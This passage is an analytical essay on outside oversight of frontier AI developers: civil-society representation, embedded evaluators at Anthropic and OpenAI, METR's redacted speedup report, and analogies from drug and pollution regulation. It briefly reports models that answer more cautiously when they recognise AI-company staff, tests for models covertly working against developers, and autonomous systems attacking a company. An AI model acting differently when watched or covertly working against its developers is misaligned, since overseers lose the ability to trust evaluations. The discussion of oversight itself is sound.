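The activists had good arguments about trial design. Researchers wanted "clean" data, so they excluded patients with unusual test results or previous treatment. Terry Sutton, who was at risk of going blind from an infection, could not join a trial because he had already taken another drug. His roommate was putting off treatment so he would still qualify for a better trial later. Other patients lied to get into trials or secretly took additional medicines. The strict rules were unfair, and they also made the data unreliable.

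Some medical researchers already agreed. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor, contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups of patients, with "pragmatic" ones, which include the messiness of ordinary practice because doctors have to treat ordinary patients. James explained the distinction in his newsletter, and activists took the pragmatic side. They also argued that women, drug users and ethnic minorities should have access to trials, because this was fair and because results from middle-class white men might not apply to everyone.

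Trials began to admit a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines. Activists became full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development and helped decide which studies got money. They also sat on hospital review boards and attended FDA advisory meetings as representatives. The fights that followed the 1987 approval of AZT, the first AIDS drug, fundamentally changed how the FDA works, according to *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of Epstein's later book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. In 1992 the agency adopted rules that let drugs for serious illnesses onto the market on early evidence, such as blood counts. Drug companies also stood to gain from faster approval, so not everyone opposed the activists on this point.

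The AIDS activists' success raised the question of whom they represented. Most of the leading activists were white, middle-class, well-educated men. The NIH required their formal body, whose members were elected, to represent all communities affected by HIV, but gay men continued to dominate it. A prominent gay researcher asked what right the activists had to speak for the gay community when he belonged to it too. One activist, who later went to medical school, concluded: "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists."

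As the insiders learned more and the benefits of the existing drugs came into doubt, several leading activists, mainly on the East Coast, moved back towards the fastidious view of trials because they wanted solid data. Others accused them of losing touch with patients and falling for the prestige of science. A gap opened between "lay expert" activists and what one scholar called the "lay lay" ones. These disputes, together with resentment at white men's easier access to officials, contributed to formal splits in several cities.

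Epstein saw little or no evidence that the insiders had been fundamentally co-opted. That seems right about their change of view on trials, since people often change their minds as they learn more about a subject, and doubts about the drugs were a good reason to. But the other activists had no easy way to tell learning from co-optation, because they could not follow the technical argument, and learning enough to follow it would have made them insiders too.

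The activists also had an advantage that few groups have in AI. Researchers needed patients to enroll in trials and follow the protocol, and the activists had persuaded researchers that they could influence both. An AI company needs its own staff to release a model, but it does not need the cooperation of any particular community.

### Who holds seats in European AI oversight

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, created two bodies through which outsiders advise on its enforcement. One of them, the advisory forum, advises the European Commission and a board of national representatives. Its members come from industry, start-ups, small firms, civil society and academia, and the Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. The Commission appoints them for two years and can extend their terms to four at most. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity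 and the three European standards organisations have permanent seats, but no advocacy group does.

The second body is a scientific panel of up to 60 experts. The Commission chooses them for their scientific or technical knowledge, and they must be independent of AI providers. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Commission can then investigate. The advisory forum, which includes advocacy groups, cannot trigger an investigation in this way, so it has less formal power than the panel.

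In both cases, the regulator chooses its advisers. The American AIDS activists elected their representatives, though the electorate was narrow. Appointment can produce a better balance than an election in which only the keenest vote, but an organisation that embarrasses the Commission must rely on the Commission if it wants another term. This makes the seats less contestable than Ayres and Braithwaite wanted.

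Much of the detail of the AI Act is left to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up to write European standards for AI. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. National standards bodies send the delegates and cast the votes. EU-funded organisations representing consumers, workers and environmental interests can take part in the discussions but have no vote on the final standards.

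Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence in Brussels, counted the committee's members in early 2025. More than half came from companies or consultancies, and about one in ten from civil society. The Observatory has an interest in this result, but the proportions are unsurprising, since standards work takes years and companies can pay people to do it.

Participants in Renaissance Numérique's discussions described public influence on legislation as U-shaped. Organisations can do a lot to put a subject on the agenda and to criticise the results, but much less while officials are making the decisions. The participants suspected that organisations may lack this early influence in standard-setting, because the first discussions can take place in private.

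### A moratorium call and four open letters

The range of opinion within civil society became clear in 2026. On 29 September, a coalition working on digital rights, labour, racial justice, the environment and other causes demanded an immediate worldwide moratorium on frontier AI. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' conduct, reported that more than 60 organisations and experts supported the call. The Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda published the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

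The signatories wanted governments to ban the development, financing and sale of such models, companies to stop work on them, and investors to stop funding them. They set five conditions for lifting the ban. Independent assessors would have to certify models before release, and companies would have to disclose their safety spending, incidents and failed tests. Companies and their executives would face civil and criminal liability for failing to prevent harm. Governments would prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, and impose strict limits on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

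In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compared four other public statements from the same months, which called for different things. He directs the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind one of the four, *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*.

| Statement (2026) | Signatories | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | US government help to buy time and strengthen oversight |
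| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, September | More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil society representatives | Standard terms for evaluators working inside companies |
| Moratorium call, September | More than 60 organisations and experts | An immediate halt, with conditions for lifting it |
| *Trust Needs Evidence*, October | 141 academics, civil society leaders, company staff and officials | Shared international standards for independent evaluation |
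| *Centering Human Rights*, October | 84 academics, organisations and technical experts, mostly from outside the West | Inclusive oversight centred on human rights |

All four letters that Pielemeier compared treated independent oversight as essential, and three called for shared standards. But different organisers wrote them at about the same time without working together, and few people signed more than one. He took this as a sign of poor coordination. It may also reflect real disagreement, which better coordination would not remove.

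The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI development should continue before oversight exists. The moratorium's supporters want it to stop until then. A letter about the terms on which evaluators work inside companies is based on the assumption that development will continue. The company employees took a position between the two. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

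The groups also disagree about how far to trust the companies. In September, the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, replied in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that nobody could trust the industry to regulate itself. She still thought people should believe the industry's warnings, and she demanded strict regulation.

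A company that decides to involve civil society can therefore choose its partners. It is unlikely to bring in an organisation that wants it to close the project, and such an organisation might well refuse to join. Even if everyone acts in good faith, the groups that end up inside will mostly be those that think development can continue safely under supervision. So the presence of some nonprofits inside a company is poor evidence that civil society as a whole accepts what the company is doing.

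### Too few people able to evaluate frontier models

Both the moratorium's supporters and the people who want evaluators inside companies are relying on a small profession. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Krywko reported that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told him that an audit team needs someone who understands each role on the development team, because it cannot audit a job that none of its members understands. These specialists can usually earn much more working for the developers.

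Recruiting more people would solve only part of the problem. Transluce found that frontier models behaved slightly differently depending on whom they identified as the user, and gave more cautious answers to AI company staff. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that newer models' reasoning no longer showed this and that the field did not really know how to solve the problem.

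The shortage also limits how much adding monitors helps. Suppose that a share *u* of faults lies in specialities that no outside organisation covers, and that each monitor independently misses any other fault with probability *m*. Then *k* monitors all miss a given fault with probability *u* + (1 − *u*)*m*ᵏ. If *m* is 30% and outside organisations cover specialities containing only 80% of the faults, two monitors together miss about 27% of all faults, three times as many as with full coverage. Adding more monitors with the same specialities cannot bring that figure below 20%. One organisation with a rare skill would then be more useful than several with the usual ones.

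The shortage of qualified organisations also affects legitimacy, because a regulator or company with few to choose from cannot be particular about whom they represent. Training people from unions or patient groups, as the AIDS activists trained themselves, would widen the choice. But Harrington and Lein had trial protocols to learn from, whereas much of the important evidence on frontier models is confidential.

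### The case against more participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2022) opposed the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argued that wider participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses so many resources that it creates injustices. He also argued that it is morally short-sighted, causes oversights of its own, and is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it.

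The first objection, which matters most to the argument, is that participation needs a justification because it takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) list the conditions that Himmelreich thought could justify it: coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, or involvement in a shared cooperative system. He argued that AI meets none of them by itself. A court that uses AI was already coercive, and the pervasive effects come from the social structures in which people use the technology.

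They replied that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because hospitals, banks and courts have adopted it so widely that nobody in a modern society can opt out. They also argued that nobody can separate an AI system's effects from those of the society around it, because its designers build values into it, for example when they define what counts as "fair". They agreed with Himmelreich that involving everybody is neither feasible nor desirable, but they wanted representative groups to have real decision-making power, including the power to refuse a system before anyone builds it. The moratorium's supporters tried to exercise that power two years later.

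Their point about opting out proves less than they need. Nobody can easily opt out of banking either, yet most people accept that legislators and regulators should govern it without citizens' panels. The difficulty of opting out shows that somebody legitimate has to control AI, but not whether that should be a regulator, a representative group or both. Himmelreich's claim about effects fits a hiring tool better than a frontier model. If a frontier model helped somebody make a biological weapon, the victims might have had no dealings with the company or its customers, and it would be odd to blame existing social structures for all the harm. The demand for legitimacy is therefore stronger for frontier AI than for most of the systems he had in mind.

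In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) described eight arguments against democratising AI that seem plausible but rest on misconceptions, though they accepted that democratisation may have drawbacks.

Himmelreich's objection about duplication holds only where the additional participants substitute for existing institutions rather than complement them. His objection about resources is harder to answer, because organisations that can spare a specialist to fill in a consultation dozens of pages long will always be better represented than those that cannot.

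He did not want to leave AI to companies, and proposed making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Tripartism fits that proposal reasonably well, and needs far fewer people than public participation in the design of every system would.

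## What outside monitors may see and publish

Even after a company lets in an outside monitor, the monitor depends on the company for almost everything it learns. The company decides which systems the monitor may open, which employees may talk to it and how much of the evidence it may publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) noted in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually granted deep access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely saw. That changed somewhat in the autumn of 2026, when evaluators working at Anthropic and OpenAI began to describe the conditions they worked under.

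### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Anthropic had made a similar promise and was the first of the two to carry it out. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team from METR, an independent evaluator, received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

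A company that is barred from vetoing an evaluator's report may be able to remove the details that would have made it convincing. Anthropic, for example, can still require narrow redactions. It also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access and more limited rights to publish. Accenture is a business, so working with it does not involve civil society.

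OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator studies | What it may use | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Much of what an employee can use, including internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions |
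| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, before publishing what employees tell it |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | First phase covers one run |
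| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Goodfire's own analysis platform | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, sent six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and the two sides intend to do a fuller assessment in 2027.

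Under the terms Transluce published, OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team beforehand and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to make these checks before giving outsiders access, but OpenAI could also use them to keep out a critic. During the pilot Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so a refusal would at least cause the company some embarrassment.

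Disagreements go to OpenAI's contact person, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly. The committee is formally independent of the company's management, but the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so everyone who hears a disagreement has ties to the company.

The rule about internal-only models is the most restrictive. Companies often use their newest models internally long before the public hears of them. Transluce may study at least one such model but may not publish any results about it, though the committee will see those results.

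Critics thought that OpenAI had broken its word. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that the assessors had narrow assignments and could not read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

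Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily invited credible partners, but thought it had fallen short of Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem right. He was doubtful about Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, because its assessment looked to him much like contract work. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI researchers, who will use it to make improvements. This is useful, but closer to consultancy than to oversight.

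### Talking to employees

Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator who reads only the documents a company hands over can check whether those documents are accurate, but will not know which ones are missing. A researcher who has spent two years on a model may know that a worrying test result was left out of the safety file.

Under Apollo's terms, the evaluators can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They also cannot publish anything they learn from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. By Von Arx's reading, only two of the four assessors could talk to employees at all. NPR reported OpenAI's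 answer that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

The confirmation rule has a reasonable purpose, since a casual remark may be wrong and one employee's grievance should not become a published finding. The rule about unapproved contacts is harder to defend. An employee with bad news about a manager has to let the company know before passing it on, so outside monitors lose much of their advantage over an official inspector.

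Employees also have to think about their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three researchers over an accusation that they had shared information with METR, and a dispute followed. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and outsiders can't easily tell a leak from a warning. But such dismissals can make other employees more careful even if they don't know who was right. The simplest protection would be a channel that everyone knows to be lawful, in which employees may tell an embedded evaluator anything relevant to safety and the evaluator, not the employee, is responsible for keeping it confidential.

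### What evaluators had asked for

Two months before OpenAI's announcement, many of the people who do this work set out five conditions for it in an open letter in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. A company should invite several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. They should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. Their access should equal that of the company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data.

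OpenAI met the second condition by choosing four organisations with different specialities, but it fell well short of the fifth. Transluce's access to the Safety and Security Committee comes close to what the signatories wanted from boards, whereas the restrictions on Apollo talking to employees conflict with the signatories' demand for candid one-to-one conversations. The letter also refers to AEF-1, a standard set of terms that Transluce has promised to use when it documents its conditions.

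The letter's signatories accepted redactions, made through a time-limited process, to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety. These grounds are broad enough that a company could cite intellectual property to justify nearly every cut Anthropic made in METR's report, and the letter names nobody to settle disputes over whether a cut was necessary.

Some of the signatories work for evaluators, including Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce and Charles Foster of METR, who both signed in a personal capacity. Apollo had gone further on 29 September, arguing in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it announced a pilot with "scoped rules of access". This was defensible, since some access is better than none and Apollo obtained the right to explain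 publicly how its conditions limited its work. But the episode suggests that evaluators have limited bargaining power, because a company has little reason to offer the terms they regard as a minimum if they will accept less.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research is the best test so far of what an outsider can learn and pass on. The speedup matters because an AI that helps build its successor could shorten the time people have to notice a danger.

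In a public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR read a private version of that report and reviewed it separately in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

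The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, so most of it took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. They studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures from several stages of training, the computing power that went into each, staff numbers, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

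METR planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the idea midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Unlike an inspector with legal powers, METR could not insist on the check and could only tell its readers that it had been dropped.

For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

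When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

The final conclusion also drew on evidence that readers cannot see. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. On a simple proportional split, if the rate had doubled, AI would have added 0.8 times the old rate; if it had risen to 1.3 times the old rate, AI would have added only 0.24 times the old rate. Because the share and the total are both uncertain, the amount attributable to AI is more uncertain than either.

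METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described early signs of this. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code twelve times faster may still have to wait for training runs.

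Anthropic's redactions then removed most of the evidence behind these conclusions, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR used its right to disclose the cuts and published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It noted that some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

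METR also disclosed pressures on itself. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR added that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Depending on companies for access can lead to capture.

### Secrets and what a reader can check

Anthropic has given two general reasons for keeping some safety information private. Malicious people could use some of it, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold details of a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, for example. For the METR report, however, Anthropic relied on the argument that the material could accelerate other developers.

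Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. His argument deserves serious consideration, because if rapid progress is the danger, a report that helped competitors speed up would make things worse. Even learning that a particular bottleneck has been removed could save a rival months of searching.

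The same redaction also protects Anthropic's profits, and a reader cannot tell which purpose it serves. Some of the redacted items seem less useful to rivals than others. A detailed account of a bottleneck could guide another company's research, while an estimate of how quickly algorithms have improved mostly shows that improvement is possible. Anthropic, which benefits from secrecy, made each of these judgements alone. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published in the online law journal *Just Security*, Nossel and Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

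Readers can check the public part of the benchmark analysis and see how much the answer depends on METR's choices. METR's published argument also used scores for internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Including the internal models made that argument implausible. The terms Transluce accepted at OpenAI would not have let it publish such a comparison.

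A reader cannot check the estimate that 80% of the increase came from AI, or whether any bottleneck will slow things down. For these, the reader has to trust METR, and how much that costs depends on what METR concluded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a company has crossed some dangerous threshold. An honest evaluator notices a crossing 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it reports that all is well, the remaining probability of danger is

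0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 4.8%.

Suppose that the evaluator keeps quiet about a quarter of the crossings it notices, because it wants to come back next year. It then reports that all is well in 40% of dangerous cases, and the probability of danger after a reassuring report is 0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8), or about 9.1%, roughly double what it would be if the evaluator reported every crossing it noticed. An alarming report is as convincing as before, since this evaluator never invents an alarm.

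Redactions therefore do the most to weaken trust in reassuring findings. METR's conclusion was less comfortable than Anthropic's public statement in August, so there is little reason to suspect that METR softened it to please the company. The suspicion that METR wanted to please Anthropic still has some basis, because the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already named the speed of AI research as his first concern, and a finding that it was high supported his call for a slowdown. Readers also cannot rule out that METR made an honest mistake in interpreting evidence that nobody else is allowed to examine.

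### Parliament asks for the report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the complete METR safety report. Byrne gave the company until 4 December to supply it or justify each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to give the committee either the full report or the omitted material. Its head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, which she called serious, but that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She gave this one reason for all the redactions and did not go through them individually. She accepted that withholding the information made METR's work hard for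 others to verify, and described this as a trade-off the company was still assessing.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but saw no reason why a committee should not read them in private. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

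Byrne's argument is logically stronger. A rival learns nothing from a document that stays in a locked room, so White's argument supports secrecy from the public far better than secrecy from Parliament. Anthropic could reasonably answer that a committee of MPs is poorly suited to keeping secrets worth billions, since its members lack the training to interpret the data and it usually publishes evidence. But that objection would support choosing a reader who can interpret the data and keep it confidential.

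The UK's AI Security Institute is an obvious candidate to brief the committee on whether the redacted evidence supported METR, because it has technical staff and experience with confidential material. White's letter praised Anthropic's partnership with the institute. But in September, Ruberry (2026) had reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

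Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar general rule, under which the public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would get the full version. They note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. For the most delicate material, a few members of an audit team could read it on the company's premises under a tighter confidentiality agreement. Several of the coauthors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce and would gain from a larger auditing profession, but the comparison with financial auditing does not depend on that.

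Commons committees can formally demand papers, but they have little power to enforce a demand, especially against an American company that keeps the evidence in the United States. In Bovens's terms, the committee can ask questions and pass judgement, but it can hardly impose consequences. Congress is better placed to obtain the evidence, and the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that it subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agreed.

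### Who judges a trade secret under toxics law

The same conflict arose over industrial chemicals in the United States forty years earlier. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. It requires factories to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Chemical companies objected that a competitor could work out a secret process from the names of the substances.

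Congress allowed firms to withhold little more than the specific identity of a chemical. A firm that does so must still report the quantity and the chemical's general class, so that neighbours know, for example, that a plant released several tons of a solvent. The firm must also send the real name to the EPA with a justification showing that it has kept the name secret, that no other law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably do substantial harm to its competitive position, and that rivals could not readily discover the name by analysing the product.

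Anyone may then petition the EPA to review the claim. If the agency finds the claim inadequate, the firm can defend it, and whichever side loses can go to federal court. The law set a fine of $25,000 for a frivolous claim. Doctors and nurses can get the name when they need it to treat a patient, usually after signing a confidentiality agreement. If a committee of Congress asks in writing, the EPA must also give it the information the agency holds, including trade secrets. Companies have rarely claimed secrecy under this law.

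METR's table of redacted evidence partly serves the same purpose as stating the general class of the withheld material, because it shows readers what kind of thing is missing. The other safeguards have no counterpart at Anthropic or OpenAI. The companies do not have to justify each redaction to a body outside their control, journalists and rival evaluators cannot challenge redactions, and there is no penalty for redacting too much.

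A similar rule for AI would not necessarily have made METR's evidence public. The 1986 law tests whether disclosure would harm the firm, without weighing that harm against the information's value to everyone else. Anthropic might well have met that test for much of the redacted material. The gain would have come from having someone other than Anthropic check, and from a committee's right to read the answer. The rule would also need an agency able to judge whether a training measurement is valuable to a competitor, which is much harder than judging whether a chemical's name is.

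### The Tamiflu trials

Medicine went further and made publication the default. The best-known fight was over Tamiflu, an influenza drug made by the Swiss company Roche. Governments stockpiled it against a pandemic, and Britain spent more than £400 million on it.

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, concluded in 2006 that Tamiflu reduced complications such as pneumonia. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that this conclusion rested on a paper that pooled ten Roche trials, only two of which had appeared in journals. The reviewers, led by Tom Jefferson, asked Roche for the data. Roche offered some of it under a confidentiality agreement that would have prevented them from revealing that the agreement existed, and the reviewers refused. Readers can't allow for missing evidence if they don't know it is missing, which is why METR's right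 to disclose Anthropic's redactions is valuable.

The reviewers wanted the clinical study reports, which run to thousands of pages and describe a trial's plan, methods and results in far more detail than a journal article. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, held many of these reports. It had refused on commercial grounds to give other Cochrane researchers reports on two slimming drugs, until the European Ombudsman found against it in 2010. The agency then began to release reports on request, including to Jefferson's team. Roche released its remaining Tamiflu reports in 2013, after a long public campaign by the reviewers and the *British Medical Journal*.

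The review that followed in 2014 found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It found no reliable evidence that the drug kept people out of hospital, and it found that the drug increased vomiting. The following year another team, with funding originally from Roche, analysed individual patients' data and found fewer hospital admissions among treated patients who actually had influenza. The argument continued, but access to the evidence meant that the two sides could point to where they differed, such as which patients to count, and that other researchers could judge.

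In October 2014 the European Medicines Agency adopted a policy of publishing the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug. Companies may propose redactions and must explain each one, but the agency makes the final decision, and in the first year it rejected most of the proposed commercial redactions. Readers must accept terms that bar competitors from using the reports to win approval for their own products. The agency suspended most publication at the end of 2018, while it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and took years to resume it.

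The agency could insist because companies need its approval to sell a drug in Europe, and no evaluator of frontier AI has that kind of power over a developer. Drug companies also had less to lose. Patents protected Tamiflu, so a rival who read the trial reports could not copy the drug, while an AI company's training methods often have no protection except secrecy. That justifies a longer delay in publishing AI evidence than clinical data, but not a permanent one. Training methods age quickly, and a measurement that would help a competitor in November 2026 may be of little use two years later. If redactions expired after a fixed period unless the company persuaded an outside body to extend them, readers could eventually check METR's judgement, and evaluators would know from the start to expect that check.

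## Who pays the monitors

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its eleven weeks inside the company, as Bot Mutiny reported. Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, and METR used most of them to analyse data. The usual worry that a hired inspector will find whatever its client pays it to find therefore doesn't apply. But METR still needs things that only AI companies can provide, which gives it a reason not to annoy them.

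### Dependence without bribery

Payment is the most familiar cause of dependence. When firms choose and pay their own auditors, strict auditors lose clients to lenient ones, even without bribery. An organisation funded by donations has to keep its donors, some of whom own shares in the companies it examines. Evaluators may also hope to work for those companies, which pay far more than nonprofits do, or hope that a company will give them access again next year. They may also have friends or partners on a company's staff whom a harsh report would embarrass.

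Most of these pressures work in the same way. Suppose a company can give an evaluator something worth *V*, such as a contract, a job or another year of access, and an unwelcome finding lowers the chance of getting it by *d*. If the evaluator softens the finding, there is a probability *c* that somebody exposes this, and the evaluator then loses *R* in reputation. The evaluator gains by softening when *dV* is greater than *cR*. For example, if another year of access is worth 100, a harsh report cuts the chance of it by 30 percentage points and the loss from exposure is 200, then the evaluator gains by softening if the chance of exposure is below 15%. That chance is low when the company has redacted most of the evidence.

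Few evaluators would deliberately make this calculation. The pressure is more likely to affect small decisions, such as which of two plausible interpretations of the data to include in the summary.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to reduce such dependence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. An audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory,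 would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements at all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test different terms. They put a random half of the 473 plants that needed such an audit in two heavily polluted regions under new rules for two years. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest margin. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated a random 20% of the readings for the same pollutants in the same places.

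In the second year the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked plants still under the old rules and found that many of the ordinary audit reports were false. For particulates from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Such readings make a plant look legal without making it look suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

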